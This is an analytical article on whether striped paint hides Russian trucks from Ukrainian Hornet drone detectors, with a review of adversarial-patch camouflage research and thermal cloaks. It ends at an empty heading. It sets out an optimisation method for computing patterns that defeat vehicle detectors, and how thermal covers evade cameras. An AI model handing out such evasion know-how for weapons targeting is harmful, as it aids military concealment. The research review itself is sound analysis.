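A Hornet doesn't have to make that prediction. Its tracker measures the truck's position in every frame and corrects the course until impact, so an initial error in estimating the truck's heading soon stops mattering. UNIAN's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны* cites Ukrainian analysts who object that naval dazzle was designed to mislead optical rangefinders and worked only for large ships at long distances. They conclude that the approach makes practically no sense against machine vision. But their objection rules out only the naval mechanism. Periscope operators could recognize a dazzle-painted ship as a ship, whereas the stripes could still prevent the drone's software from classifying the vehicle as a truck.

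### What stripes may do to a detector

Geert De Cubber, who studies autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that dazzle patterns would certainly affect a detector's performance if they were missing from its training data. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, agreed that the paint puts the vehicle outside the training distribution and thought it might be more effective than many people realise. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from his UT Radionavigation Laboratory, calls the models' dependence on very specific features "brittleness".

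A model may have learned to recognise a truck by a dark windscreen above a plain bonnet, round wheels against a darker underside, and a straight line where the cab meets the cargo bed. Stripes add strong edges in all those places, and because the Russians painted the wheels too, even the circles are harder to pick out. The stripes don't change the truck's outer shape, but if the model relies too little on that shape, the confidence score falls below the threshold and no prompt appears.

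Military models may be more vulnerable to unusual paint than ordinary ones. De Cubber says developers have to keep them narrow, because a model trained on military buses must not label school buses as military. A detector that recognizes only a limited range of appearances is more likely to miss a real army truck in strange paint.

Neither De Cubber nor Humphreys gives a figure for the loss, but some evidence suggests it may be small. According to Charter97 (2026), the Russian Telegram channel Two Majors showed a striped KamAZ to the chatbots Perplexity, Gemini and Grok, and said they easily recognised both the truck and the camouflage. This shows that stripes leave some of a truck's recognisable features intact, but it is weak evidence about the Hornet because these chatbots run on far larger models than a drone can carry. A truck that fills a photograph is also much easier to recognise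 than one a few hundred metres away.

### How many pixels a stripe covers

The truck and its painted stripes both cover fewer pixels as the drone's distance from them increases. The Hornet's lens and sensor are not public, so the figures here are for an assumed camera with 1,280 pixels across a 60-degree view. At a distance *d*, the picture is 2*d* × tan 30° wide, or about 1.15*d*. At 400 metres it spans 462 metres, and each pixel covers 36 cm. An 8-metre truck seen from the side is about 22 pixels long, and a 30 cm stripe is less than one pixel wide. The table gives the same calculation for other distances and for stripes twice as wide.

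| Distance | 8 m truck, side view | 30 cm stripe | 60 cm stripe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 18 pixels | 0.7 pixels | 1.3 pixels |
| 400 m | 22 pixels | 0.8 pixels | 1.7 pixels |
| 300 m | 30 pixels | 1.1 pixels | 2.2 pixels |
| 200 m | 44 pixels | 1.7 pixels | 3.3 pixels |
| 100 m | 89 pixels | 3.3 pixels | 6.7 pixels |

A camera needs at least two pixels for each pair of black and white stripes to reproduce the pattern. With 30 cm stripes, this camera reaches that limit at about 330 metres. Vibration, compression and an imperfect lens would shorten the distance. So would a detector that shrinks the picture before processing it, as many small ones do. Shrinking the picture to 640 pixels across halves every figure in the table.

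Beyond that distance, the narrow black and white stripes mostly blur into grey and their false edges disappear. The truck looks grey instead of green, which may still lower the detector's score a little if it relies on colour. The false edges become visible only when the drone is closer, where they are less useful because the tracker may already have locked on.

Wider stripes would stay distinct from farther away, with 60 cm stripes reaching the two-pixel limit at around 665 metres, outside the Hornet's usual lock range. The published reports don't give the width of the stripes on any truck, and the result depends heavily on the lens, since a narrower field of view would resolve thin stripes from farther away. A uniform colour, such as the orange that Andriushchenko saw, remains visible despite the blur at any distance, whatever the reason for using it.

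### Why the same paint may help a tracker

A tracker only has to find its stored image patch again in each new frame. A dark green truck beside dark green trees is hard to track because several nearby places match the patch almost as well as the truck does. A striped truck matches by a wider margin. The stripes' strong edges, which make the truck unlike the vehicles in the detector's training images, therefore help the tracker.

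Because stripes repeat, a tracker that slips sideways by one pair of stripes can still find a good match. With 30 cm stripes the error is 60 cm, which is unlikely to save an 8-metre truck. The blurring of stripes into grey at a distance could cause more trouble. A tracker that locked on to a grey shape at 450 metres has to follow it as bands emerge during the dive. It should manage this if its software refreshes the stored image patch, but it might lose the truck if the software keeps the first one. Nobody has published a test of this on the Hornet.

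### The person watching the video

A striped truck is far easier for a person to spot than a green one. Newdick points out that the paint makes sense only where no Ukrainian is likely to be looking, even through a camera, and is presumably meant to disrupt the autonomous search rather than the final approach. If the operator sees the truck and places the cursor on it, the detector's failure to recognize it doesn't matter.

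The paint matters more when operators depend on the detector's prompts. If the detector flags a passing truck with probability *D* and the operator independently notices it unaided with probability *H*, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − (1 − *D*)(1 − *H*). In a made-up example, stripes cut *D* from 0.8 to 0.3. The truck's chance of discovery then falls from 94 to 79 per cent if an attentive operator is watching one video feed and *H* is 0.7, but from 84 to 44 per cent if the operator is watching several feeds and *H* is 0.2. Real operators and detectors probably miss many of the same distant or half-hidden trucks, so assuming independence overstates their combined chance of finding one. The calculation also leaves out any increase in *H* that the stripes may cause.

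Hornet operators apparently do much of the searching for targets themselves at present. But the Azov officer said that automation lets his unit launch several drones at once, and RFE/RL notes that one person could oversee several Hornets as they search for targets. If crews start working that way routinely, the paint could become more useful to Russia.

### Other cameras and other training

Critics also often point to thermal cameras. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, told France 24 that dazzle paint would offer very little protection against a drone that mainly used thermal images, because it doesn't change how the vehicle looks in infrared. This is broadly right, though black paint warms more than white in the sun, so the stripes might show faintly on a bright day. Defense Express, quoted by Lrytas, adds that an operator with a thermal camera might not even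 notice the paint.

The objection is weaker for the Hornet, the drone that the bloggers named. If Shumlianskyi is right, the Hornet normally flies with daytime cameras, and its thermal camera was still experimental in the spring. Crews would have to fit a thermal camera and train the detector on thermal images before they could avoid the problem this way.

Developers could also train the detector to recognize striped trucks. Newdick suggests that a drone could search for the stripes and treat them as a sign of a hostile vehicle, since nothing else on the battlefield resembles them. The paint would then make the trucks easier to find. Humphreys agrees that the advantage is temporary, but he thinks retraining would take thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles, after which the Russians could change the pattern and start again. That is plausible for hand-painted trucks, though the Russians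 would need to know when the old pattern had stopped working. A model that learns several patterns may also become less sensitive to paint in general, so each new design would protect the trucks for less time. Marijan warns that pushing such training too far risks false alarms on civilian vehicles.

### Evidence from the front

The most direct testimony comes from two Hornet operators, call signs Malina and Ziat, in Omega, a Ukrainian special forces unit on the Pokrovsk front. Malina told Okunev that the Russians believed the stripes confused the drone's target acquisition. He wouldn't say much more, except that "we welcome their painting efforts" and the Russians should keep going. He also pointed to his crew's strike statistics, but NV, which published the account, withheld them for security reasons.

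Malina has presumably seen striped trucks through a Hornet's camera, which few other commentators have. His answer suggests that the paint gives the trucks little protection from his crew and perhaps makes them easier to find. But he may be spotting them himself, so his answer doesn't show that the detector recognises them. He also has reason to sound confident in public. Omega's best-known result, first place among Ukrainian units for hits on distant targets, dates from April, before the stripes appeared.

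His unit's deputy commander for drones, call sign Chicago, said the unit now made as many successful strikes in a day as it once had in a week. He credited the Hornet, but also better tactics, experience, closer work with intelligence and faster decisions. He also mentioned continual software updates. Because so much changed at once, the rise in strikes cannot show what effect the paint had.

Other Ukrainian statements are less specific. United24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) quotes Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a drone regiment, promising on 3 June to hit "these zebras, ostriches, rhinos". He gave no data, and striped trucks had been public knowledge for only four days. About a week later, the Azov officer told Altman that Russia had no effective countermeasure. The published interview links his remarks to Newdick's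 article on the stripes, but he named only nets and men with shotguns every 50 metres along important roads, and didn't assess the paint.

Brave1's spokesman told RFE/RL that the Russians were continuously testing camouflage and that Ukraine was continuously adapting, but he declined to give specifics. His statement fits Humphreys's expectation of repeated retraining, though he could reasonably have said the same if the stripes had made no difference. One of the Russian bloggers who reported the stripes thought they were unlikely to affect modern algorithms and said that only combat experience would show whether they did.

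The scale of use should have produced plenty of that experience. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, cites a defence source who said on 2 September that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting. The figure comes from one unnamed source, and the article places the targets inside Russia, whereas most of the strikes described above took place in occupied Ukraine. If the total is roughly right, crews were using about 110 Hornets a day and would have met striped trucks many times unless the paint was rare.

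### Why there is no detection rate

Neither side appears to have published a measured detection rate for striped vehicles. According to France 24, a Russian Telegram channel put the Hornet's overall success rate above 80 per cent, but it didn't separate target recognition from flight performance, or striped trucks from plain ones.

Counts of destroyed trucks can't show how often Hornets succeed or whether striped paint affects that rate. Clément Molin, who maps the war from published videos, counted 600 Russian cargo trucks destroyed or damaged in June and another 240 in the first week of July, Euromaidan Press reports. The increase shows that striped paint and the other defences did not stop the campaign. Dividing his June average of 20 trucks a day by 110 Hornets gives 18 per cent, but that figure means very little as a success rate because Molin's total includes hits by other drones and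 leaves out those without clear video, and many Hornets flew against other targets.

A more basic problem is that the videos show only the trucks that were hit. Suppose 100 plain trucks and 100 striped ones pass under Hornets whose operators attack only what the detector flags. It flags 80 of the plain trucks and 40 of the striped ones, and every attack succeeds. The paint has halved the losses, but the Ukrainians can still publish 40 videos of striped trucks exploding, and viewers may conclude that the paint is useless. The 60 striped trucks that escaped leave no footage worth posting, and the drone crews may not know they were there.

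Both sides choose which footage to release. The video in *Ruscists tried to escape Ukrainian "Hornet" kamikaze drone* shows a Russian vehicle turning broadside to the drone just before a hit, while the video of the tanker that dodged came from a pro-Russian channel. Even a complete recording of an attack may not show whether the detector found the vehicle first or the operator spotted it and moved the cursor there.

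Ukraine could test the stripes cheaply by painting them on one of two captured KamAZ trucks, flying a Hornet past both at the same distances and in the same light, and comparing the detector's scores. It may well have done this already, but publishing the result would show Russia which patterns to keep.

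## Camouflage patterns computed to defeat detectors

Researchers have made many controlled comparisons using patterns computed by optimisation, but nobody has published one of striped and plain trucks. They run a detector on pictures of vehicles with and without a pattern and compare the results. The more careful experiments also test an unoptimised patch of the same size as a control, such as random noise or an ordinary cargo marking. The results for these controls are the most relevant to the striped trucks, because the soldiers who painted the stripes presumably had no access to the Hornet's model.

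### How a program finds a pattern

The program makes many small changes to a random texture, each chosen to lower the detector's confidence score, while the detector's own numbers stay fixed. A texture tuned to a single picture would fail as soon as the camera moved, so the program averages over many pictures, angles, distances and kinds of light. Research groups differ in the details, but the objective usually has this form:

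*p*\* = arg minₚ { E[*S*(*R*(*x*, *p*, *c*))] + *a* *N*(*p*) + *b* *V*(*p*) }

Here *p* is the pattern, stored as a grid of colours, and *x* is a background picture. The conditions *c* are the camera's angle and distance and the lighting. *R* is the software that draws a vehicle wearing pattern *p* into picture *x* under conditions *c*, and *S* is the detector's highest score for a vehicle in the resulting image. E is the average over many choices of *x* and *c*. *N* is a penalty for colours that a printer cannot produce, and *V* is a penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring points, which a camera would blur anyway. *a* and *b* set how much each penalty counts. "Arg min" picks the pattern *p*\* that makes the whole sum smallest.

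The program works out each change by tracing the score back through the model, so it needs the weights of the target model or of a close substitute.

A pattern computed to work across many pictures is less effective than one computed for a single picture. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) measured the difference on a segmentation model, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. With a separate pattern computed for each of 24 pictures, the model lost 47 per cent of the vehicle's pixels outside the area the pattern covered. With a single pattern computed for 855 training pictures, it lost only 6.5 per cent on the same 24. A dramatic before-and-after picture therefore means little unless the same pattern also works on other vehicles and from other positions.

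### The first tests from above

In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020), Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues tried to use adversarial patches to hide parked aircraft, which are hard to cover with nets. Most of the team came from the Dutch research organisation TNO, and some came from the defence ministry. They attacked YOLOv2, a fast and widely used detector, using pictures of real aircraft from DOTA, a public collection of satellite and aerial images. They added the patches digitally and never printed one.

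The effect was measured in average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that combines how many of the real objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are correct. The detector's results on the unmodified pictures counted as the right answers, so the starting score was 100. A patch covering 4 per cent of the box around an aircraft cut the score to 5.6. On a Tu-95 that patch would be about 10 metres wide. Random noise of the same size cut the score to 52.3, so about half of the loss came from covering part of the aircraft. The benefit of optimisation was clearer at 1 per cent of the box, where the patch cut the score to 37.8 and noise cut it to 94.0. Laying the patch beside the aircraft worked poorly, and so did a less colourful version.

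According to Shrestha and colleagues, Andrew Du and colleagues fixed printed patches on and near real cars in 2022, filmed them from above and reported that the effect seen in computer tests carried over. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, give physical results for a similar set-up and credit them to an earlier publication. The detector was YOLOv3, further trained on overhead photographs of cars. The camera filmed from about 40 metres up in a side street and from a drone 60 metres above a car park.

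On the street, a printed roof patch of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres cut the car's average score to between 20 and 34 per cent of normal. A car that normally scored 0.9 would drop to roughly 0.2 or 0.3, too low for the detector to draw a box around it at most thresholds. In the car park, the same kind of patch left one car in the sun with 75 per cent of its normal score. The example car would still score 0.67 there and get a box at a threshold of 0.5. The abstract gives only the street results, which makes the patch look more dependable than it was.

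By contrast, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, called the physical patch attacks they tested "entirely ineffective". For *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, they hired a drone photographer to film a Jeep driving around a property in the Californian desert, with and without printed patches in the scene. They ran four versions of the Faster R-CNN detector on the footage, including one trained on drone pictures of a military Humvee in similar desert.

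Distance may explain part of the disagreement, since most of the desert footage was shot from about 120 metres up, two to three times as high as the cameras over the street and the car park. The RAND team also computed its patches on public datasets that didn't match the site, which is probably closer to what an army would have to do. But some of its assessments were qualitative, and it didn't try to cover the full range of settings. The test shows that a patch can easily fail outdoors, but "entirely ineffective" is too strong as a general verdict.

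Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, asked whether a camouflage patch might reveal the vehicle it was meant to hide. He trained a detector to find buses, cars, trucks and vans in VisDrone, a public set of drone photographs, and computed 24 digital patches to hide them. He measured detection by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if a detector misses objects or marks things that aren't there. The patches reduced the average score for vehicles from 0.55 to 0.38. A second detector, trained on ten of the patches, scored 0.68 at finding patches, so the patches were easier to find than the undisguised vehicles.

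Large, opaque patches hid vehicles best and were also the easiest to spot. The exceptions were two black-and-white patches that the patch detector almost entirely missed, with scores of 0.12 and 0.13. Van Etten suspected that they looked too different from the ten patches he had used to train the detector. If so, a few more training images would probably have enabled it to find them.

### Buildable camouflage and newer methods

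Covering a whole vehicle in a swirl of saturated colours requires a specialised printer and trained fitters. In *Texture- and Shape-Based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection*, Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024) tested designs that had to be practical. Using only simulated cars, they computed each pattern against three detectors at once (RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5). They counted the cars that a detector found in normal paint but missed in the new paint, and subtracted any that it found only in the new paint.

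The unrestricted pattern hid 96 per cent of the cars in the simulator used to compute it and 70 per cent in a more realistic one. Restricting it to blocks about 15 cm across made little difference. It hid fewer cars when the researchers also kept the windows clear and allowed only five colours taken from the surroundings. This version, which a soldier could make from coloured stickers, hid 13 per cent in the first simulator and 45 per cent in the second.

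The same experiment also tested changes to the car's shape. Deformation alone hid 79 per cent of the cars in the realistic simulator, more than any paint did, but the bodywork was allowed to move by up to two-fifths of the car's width. A real car altered that much could not be driven normally. With the five-colour pattern added, half the permitted deformation gave almost the same result.

Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, took the opposite approach and tried to make the strongest possible pattern, covering the whole car. They built a more faithful simulation of the car's surface under changing light. Because a low average score can hide a few views in which the detector finds the car easily, they also changed the program's averaging so that it spends more of its steps on the views where the pattern does worst. This change lowered average precision across six detectors from 9.7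 to 6.8.

The researchers computed the pattern against YOLOv3 and tested it on simulated pictures of a car in six kinds of weather, with the camera 5 to 20 metres away. YOLOv3's average precision dropped from 53 to 2. They then covered a 1:24 scale model of an Audi with stickers of the pattern and took about 1,200 photographs. The plain model scored 91 and the covered one 28. The effect on a real object was large, but the camera was only 20 to 50 cm away, equivalent to about 5 to 12 metres from a full-sized car. The scale-model test also used the same detector whose internal numbers the program had used to compute the pattern.

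Shrestha and colleagues limited their designs to decals that could be printed and fitted to a flat panel on a vehicle. They computed 2-metre decals in a simulated city, tested them on 2,534 views of three vehicles from 19 to 63 metres up, and compared the results with an unoptimised cargo marking of the same size. With the decals, four detectors missed 3 to 7 per cent of the vehicles they had previously found. The ordinary marking alone made them miss 1 to 5 per cent, and optimisation added at most 2.6 percentage points for any detector.

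They then printed a decal, stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed each with and without it. In the 21 pairs taken from a scaled height within the simulated range, RetinaNet detected the vehicle every time. They calculated an upper limit on the decal's true success rate, *q*, by solving (1 − *q*)²¹ = 0.05, which gives 13.3 per cent. At that rate, 21 failures in a row would happen only one time in 20. The simulated rate for similar views was 12.1 per cent, so the test was too small to show whether printing had weakened the decal.

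Even that limit may be too low, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions, and pictures from the same position tend to give the same result. Counting each position once would raise the limit to about 35 per cent. The researchers also warn against applying the figure to full-sized vehicles outdoors.

### From simulation to the field

When Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, the results were about 46 per cent less saturated than the originals. Computing the decal with the printer's real colours made it slightly weaker against two of the four detectors but stronger against three of six segmentation models, although researchers usually assume that a printer's limits weaken a pattern. Combining all the practical restrictions weakened the decal more. On one segmentation model, the success rate of a smaller decal fell from 4.2 to 0.1 per cent when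 it had to use printable colours, avoid fine detail and stay close to a plausible cargo marking.

From far away, a camera cannot resolve the fine detail in a pattern, however well it is printed. The same team designed its decals for pictures in which each pixel covers 5.6 cm of ground, so a 2-metre decal is about 36 pixels wide. The camera assumed earlier for the Hornet reaches that resolution only at about 60 metres, roughly one second before impact at 200 km/h. At 400 metres the decal would be five or six pixels wide, and the tracker would normally have locked on before the detail became visible.

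The decal's success rate fell steeply with height, even over the short range the researchers tested. Viewed from nearly overhead, the decal succeeded against one segmentation model 69 per cent of the time from 19 to 30 metres and 4 per cent from 50 to 63 metres. The four detectors revealed little about the effect of height because the decal barely affected them at any height.

The viewing angle matters most for a patch on a roof. On that segmentation model, the success rate was 29 per cent within 10 degrees of vertical, 4 per cent between 40 and 50 degrees, and zero beyond 60 degrees. A drone diving at 30 degrees below the horizontal sees the roof from 60 degrees off the vertical, which foreshortens the patch by half and brings the sides of the truck into view. To hide from such a drone, the truck would need a pattern on every surface, as on the R-PGA car.

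A camouflage pattern that works in normal light can lose most of its effect in low light. Lou and colleagues also printed an older pattern, GCAC, for their toy car. It cut the detector's average precision to 23 in normal light but only to 82 in low light, compared with 92 for the plain car. With their own pattern, the detector scored 18 in normal light and 36 in low light. That pattern was less effective on the toy car than in simulation, reducing YOLOv3's average precision by 69 per cent instead of 96 per cent.

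Woo and Lee added simulated rain, fog and snow while computing patches, to prepare them for bad weather. They concluded that this didn't help, because the detector's scores fell less than with patches computed without weather. But their figures for average precision, where lower means a more effective patch, slightly favor including weather (4.1 with it and 6.0 without for the roof patch), so the question seems open.

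Dirt is harder to simulate and has received less attention. In the desert test, bright sun put glare on the Jeep, trees hid parts of it and its wheels threw up dust. Hartnett and colleagues noted that these effects made the vehicle harder to detect but also distorted the patch's colours. Mud on a supply truck would do the same and would stay until someone washed it off. A pattern that relies on exact colours in exact places is more vulnerable to this than one made of broad bands.

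### Detectors the pattern was not computed for

An army usually has to compute its camouflage pattern without knowing the opponent's model. The most encouraging result for the side using camouflage comes from Lou and colleagues, who computed a pattern against YOLOv3 and tested it on seven other models in simulation.

| Model | Average precision, plain car | Average precision, with pattern |
|---|---|---|
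| YOLOv3 (used to compute the pattern) | 53 | 2 |
| YOLOX | 74 | 3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 57 | 2 |
| Mask R-CNN | 63 | 6 |
| Deformable DETR | 59 | 2 |
| PVT | 73 | 25 |
| DINO | 90 | 74 |
| GLIP | 94 | 67 |

The pattern worked almost as well on four other detectors as on the one used to compute it. But the first six models in the table were all trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, and probably rely on some of the same features of a car. DINO and GLIP, which are foundation models (large models trained on much broader data), still found most of the cars. A drone detector is small, which may make it more vulnerable, but its developers train it on battlefield pictures that outsiders do not have. Its result could fall anywhere in the table's range.

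In less favourable conditions, the patterns have little effect that could transfer to other models. Hartnett and colleagues ran all four of their models on every picture containing a patch and found no useful effect, even when a patch was tested on the model it was computed for. Shrestha and colleagues used RetinaNet to compute their decals, but the decals worked no better on it than on the other three detectors.

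Yeghiazaryan and colleagues tested their sticker patterns only on the three detectors they had computed the patterns against, so their results don't show whether the camouflage transfers to other detectors. The results are therefore a best case for the camouflage.

An army might recover the real model from a drone's wreckage. Researchers have read unencrypted data from the Russian drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia, although nobody has reported computing a pattern from it. Ukrainian developers update their models continually, so a pattern computed from a captured drone could be out of date before anyone paints it on a truck.

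### Training the detector on computed patterns

Adversarial training makes the attack part of the detector's training. The training program computes a pattern to fool the current model, draws it on pictures of trucks that keep the label "truck", and trains the model to find the trucks. It then repeats the process against the improved model. Unlike ordinary retraining, which uses pictures of camouflage that the enemy has already tried, adversarial training can prepare a model for patterns that nobody has painted yet, as long as they resemble the computed ones.

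The method takes a lot of computing. If the program makes ten improvements to the pattern for every update of the model, training takes about 11 times as long. It can also reduce accuracy. Image classifiers trained this way usually do somewhat worse on unmodified pictures, and a small drone model has little spare capacity. A detector that learns to accept strange surfaces may also start to put boxes round sheds and wrecks.

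None of the experiments above was designed to measure these gains and losses, so they don't show how many disguised vehicles a drone detector would recover or how many false alarms it would add. A test of the defence would also need an unoptimised control. Shrestha and colleagues point out that without one, the defence would appear to remove an effect of the optimised pattern that was partly due to having any object on the roof.

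Van Etten's patch detector is a simpler defence because developers can run it beside the ordinary detector without changing that model. He tested it on his own designs and on ten older patches, including those that Adhikari and colleagues had computed for aircraft. A version trained on the ten older patches found them almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.999. The weakness of this defence is that somebody has to keep collecting examples, as the detector's failure on the two black-and-white patches shows.

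Computing a new pattern is fairly quick. Adhikari and colleagues took about 30 hours on a single graphics card to compute each of the aircraft patches. Obtaining the retrained model and then repainting the vehicles would be harder for the side trying to hide them, while the drone's developers can send the same new model file to every crew.

### Stripes painted without the opponent's model

The controls are the best laboratory evidence on the trucks because they show how a detector responds to an unfamiliar surface that nobody has tuned to a model. The table gives the share of its original performance that the detector lost in each test, measured by average precision for the aircraft and for Woo and Lee's roof patch, and by vehicles no longer found for the others. All these results are digital or simulated.

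| Test | Lost to an unoptimised pattern | Lost to a computed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Adhikari and colleagues, patch on 1% of the aircraft's box | 6% | 62% |
| Adhikari and colleagues, patch on 4% of the box | 48% | 94% |
| Woo and Lee, roof patch | 64% | 89% |
| Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, five colours, first simulator | 3% | 13% |
| Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, five colours, realistic simulator | 20% | 45% |
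| Shrestha and colleagues, roof decal, four detectors | 1–5% | 3–7% |

Optimisation helped in every experiment, but unoptimised patterns sometimes reduced detection considerably too. Soldiers could therefore paint patterns that reduce detection without knowing anything about the model. The range of 1 to 64 per cent is too wide to predict the result for any particular truck.

Part of the spread seems to come from how accurate the detector was beforehand. Woo and Lee's detector had an average precision of only 56 on plain cars, and a random patch cut that by nearly two-thirds. The detectors of Yeghiazaryan and colleagues were almost perfect in the first simulator and weaker in the realistic one, where random colours reduced their performance several times as much. A vehicle that scores just above the detection threshold needs only a small drop in score to fall below it. Detectors on drones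 perform worse than their laboratory versions and often have to detect small, distant trucks, so odd paint could matter more in the field than the low figures in the table suggest.

The stripes also differ from the controls in ways that could make them more or less effective. They cover the whole truck, including the wheels, so they stay visible from the side, and they have far higher contrast than the five background colours in the simulated test. But narrow stripes blur into grey at the distance where the Hornet normally locks on.

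Painters cannot tell from a pattern's appearance how well it will work. Shrestha and colleagues computed three decals from random sets of eight colours, with the same brightness and saturation but different hues. Their success rates against one segmentation model ranged from 3.5 to 13.6 per cent. An optimisation program can use the score after each change to improve the pattern, but a Russian unit sees only which of its trucks come back. That also depends on the route, the weather and the number of drones, so the unit could keep a useless pattern for months or abandon a helpful one after a bad week.

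Computing a pattern on a substitute model would probably help Russia less than the laboratory results suggest. Much of the pattern's advantage over ordinary paint lies in details that a camera cannot resolve at several hundred metres, and the rest depends on how closely the substitute resembles Ukraine's current model. Broad stripes of house paint are cheaper and survive mud better. They may make a detector miss some trucks near the edge of its range, but the experiments give little reason to expect them to hide a truck reliably, especially after Ukraine has trained its model on pictures of such stripes.

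## Hiding heat from thermal cameras

Hiding from a thermal camera requires a cover that changes how much heat reaches the camera. Paint and printed patterns have little effect. Most covers used at the front are cloaks and blankets for infantry. Russian soldiers were wearing raincoats with heat-insulating liners by the spring of 2023, according to a Defense Express report relayed by Kyiv Post.

### What the camera measures

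A thermal camera records the radiation arriving from each point in the scene. This depends on the temperature of the surface and on its emissivity, a number from 0 to 1 that compares the heat it radiates with that of a perfect emitter at the same temperature. Cloth, skin, soil and leaves mostly have values above 0.9. Metals typically have values of about 0.05 to 0.3, according to Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection*. A poor emitter is a good reflector, so a metallic surface mainly shows the camera the heat of whatever it faces. As a rough approximation, with temperatures in kelvin,

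*T*ₐ⁴ = *εT*⁴ + (1 − *ε*)*T*ᵣ⁴

where *T*ₐ is the temperature the surface appears to have, *T* is its real temperature, *ε* is its emissivity and *T*ᵣ is the apparent temperature of what it reflects.

A soldier stands out on a thermal camera by appearing warmer or colder than the background. The temperatures in this table are invented but realistic. The reflective cover has an emissivity of 0.3 and a real temperature of 15 °C, and the clear night sky appears to be −30 °C.

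| Scene | Background | What the soldier wears | Apparent temperature | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night, open field | 5 °C | Ordinary clothing | 18 °C | +13 |
| Night, open field | 5 °C | Cloth cover at ground temperature | 5 °C | 0 |
| Night, open field | 5 °C | Reflective cover facing the sky | −14 °C | −19 |
| Night, under trees | 5 °C | Reflective cover facing branches at 5 °C | 8 °C | +3 |
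| Sunny afternoon, open field | 40 °C | Ordinary clothing | 34 °C | −6 |
| Sunny afternoon, open field | 40 °C | Cloth cover just out of a cool dugout | 15 °C | −25 |

Thermal displays usually show warm things as white. A soldier in ordinary clothing appears as a white figure at night and a faint dark one on a hot afternoon. A reflective cover nearly hides a soldier under trees, but in the open it appears as a black shape that stands out more than ordinary clothing would.

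A cover that matches the temperature of its surroundings at sunset may be a cold patch later in the evening, because thin fabric follows the air temperature within minutes, while soil and tarmac hold the day's heat for hours. A demonstration on a single night is therefore weak evidence of how well a cover works. Jacobs (1995), in *Experimental evaluation of thermal camouflage effectiveness*, analysed five consecutive weeks of measurements in summer and winter.

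One Russian field manual tells troops to hang their blankets outside before putting them on, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian troops have a new way of hiding from night drones*. This brings the blankets to air temperature, which is close to ground temperature on an overcast night but less so after a sunny day.

### Cloaks, suits and blankets

Ukraine's best-known thermal cover is a cloak weighing up to 2.5 kg that came through Brave1, the defence-innovation initiative. *Ukrainians create invisibility cloak for protection from Russian thermal imagers and drones* (Ukrainska Pravda, 2023) quotes Mykhailo Fedorov, then deputy prime minister, as saying in October 2023 that the new cloak "blocks the radiation of heat" and makes soldiers invisible to the enemy. The Kyiv Independent described it as equipment for snipers and special forces working at night, and reported that field testing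 had already begun.

A later poncho, shown at a Brave1 exhibition in 2025, uses a polyamide fabric containing silver to lower its emissivity. According to iHLS's *Ukrainian Military Introduces Thermal-Camouflage Poncho to Counter Infrared Surveillance*, it reduces the likelihood of detection "up to 100 meters in forested terrain" and up to 250 metres in open ground. It is unclear whether the poncho hides a soldier at those distances or only beyond them, which would be a much weaker claim. The poncho has passed official certification and field trials, but the article gives no results from them.

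STG Defence, another Ukrainian company, developed its Chuhaistyr Gen 2 blanket because Western ones can cost $2,000. The company claims that the inside traps body heat and the silver-bearing outside reflects heat from the surroundings, which should help the wearer match the terrain. But a surface that faces upwards mostly reflects the sky, so how well this works probably depends on the weather and any trees overhead. A Canadian drone specialist found the blanket's visibility to a Mavic 3T, a small drone with a thermal camera, "similar to the surroundings", which is encouraging but is one observer's judgement.

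The Russian company HiderX makes similar claims. In March 2024 it said its suit works by reflecting ambient heat instead of retaining body heat, according to www1.ru (2024). Two months later it described two lighter products to the Russian state news agency TASS, according to www1.ru's *Russian Military and Their Weapons to Receive Latest Drone Camouflage* (2024). The "Kora" suit has a bark texture and supposedly makes a person invisible even to drones with thermal imagers, while the "Geometry" cloak has a pattern of broken lines meant to blur the human outline. They weigh 280 to 400 grams and can contain little insulation, so any effect must come mainly from the surface. HiderX has not disclosed the coating, and Kyiv Post found it difficult to tell whether there had been a real breakthrough. The company also claimed that about 600 suits were in use in Ukraine, according to The Blaze's *Thermal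 shielding*.

All these products have to get rid of the wearer's heat. A person gives off about 100 watts at rest and perhaps 300 when walking with a load. Each square metre of fabric loses very roughly 10 watts for every degree it is warmer than the air. A 2-square-metre cover therefore settles about 5 degrees above air temperature when the soldier is resting (100 ÷ (10 × 2)), and about 15 degrees above it when the soldier is marching. Thicker insulation only delays this warming unless the heat has another way out.

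The makers' instructions reflect this problem. A Brave1 spokesman told The Blaze that the cloak hides its wearer indefinitely "as long as the person in the cloak moves very slowly". The poncho from the 2025 exhibition has vents that release heat gradually, but it needs ten minutes to cool after about two hours of wear. Relv Camo, an American manufacturer, says its fabric works for about 13 minutes when worn, because heat passes through wherever the fabric touches the body. It works better when hung loosely from branches with air underneath. According to www1.ru (2025), a Russian cloak called "Drevoch", which appeared in December 2025, uses continuous convection to keep its outer layer from heating up. The principle is sound, because air can carry heat away without showing up much on a thermal camera, but a marching soldier would need a lot of airflow.

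### What went wrong at the front

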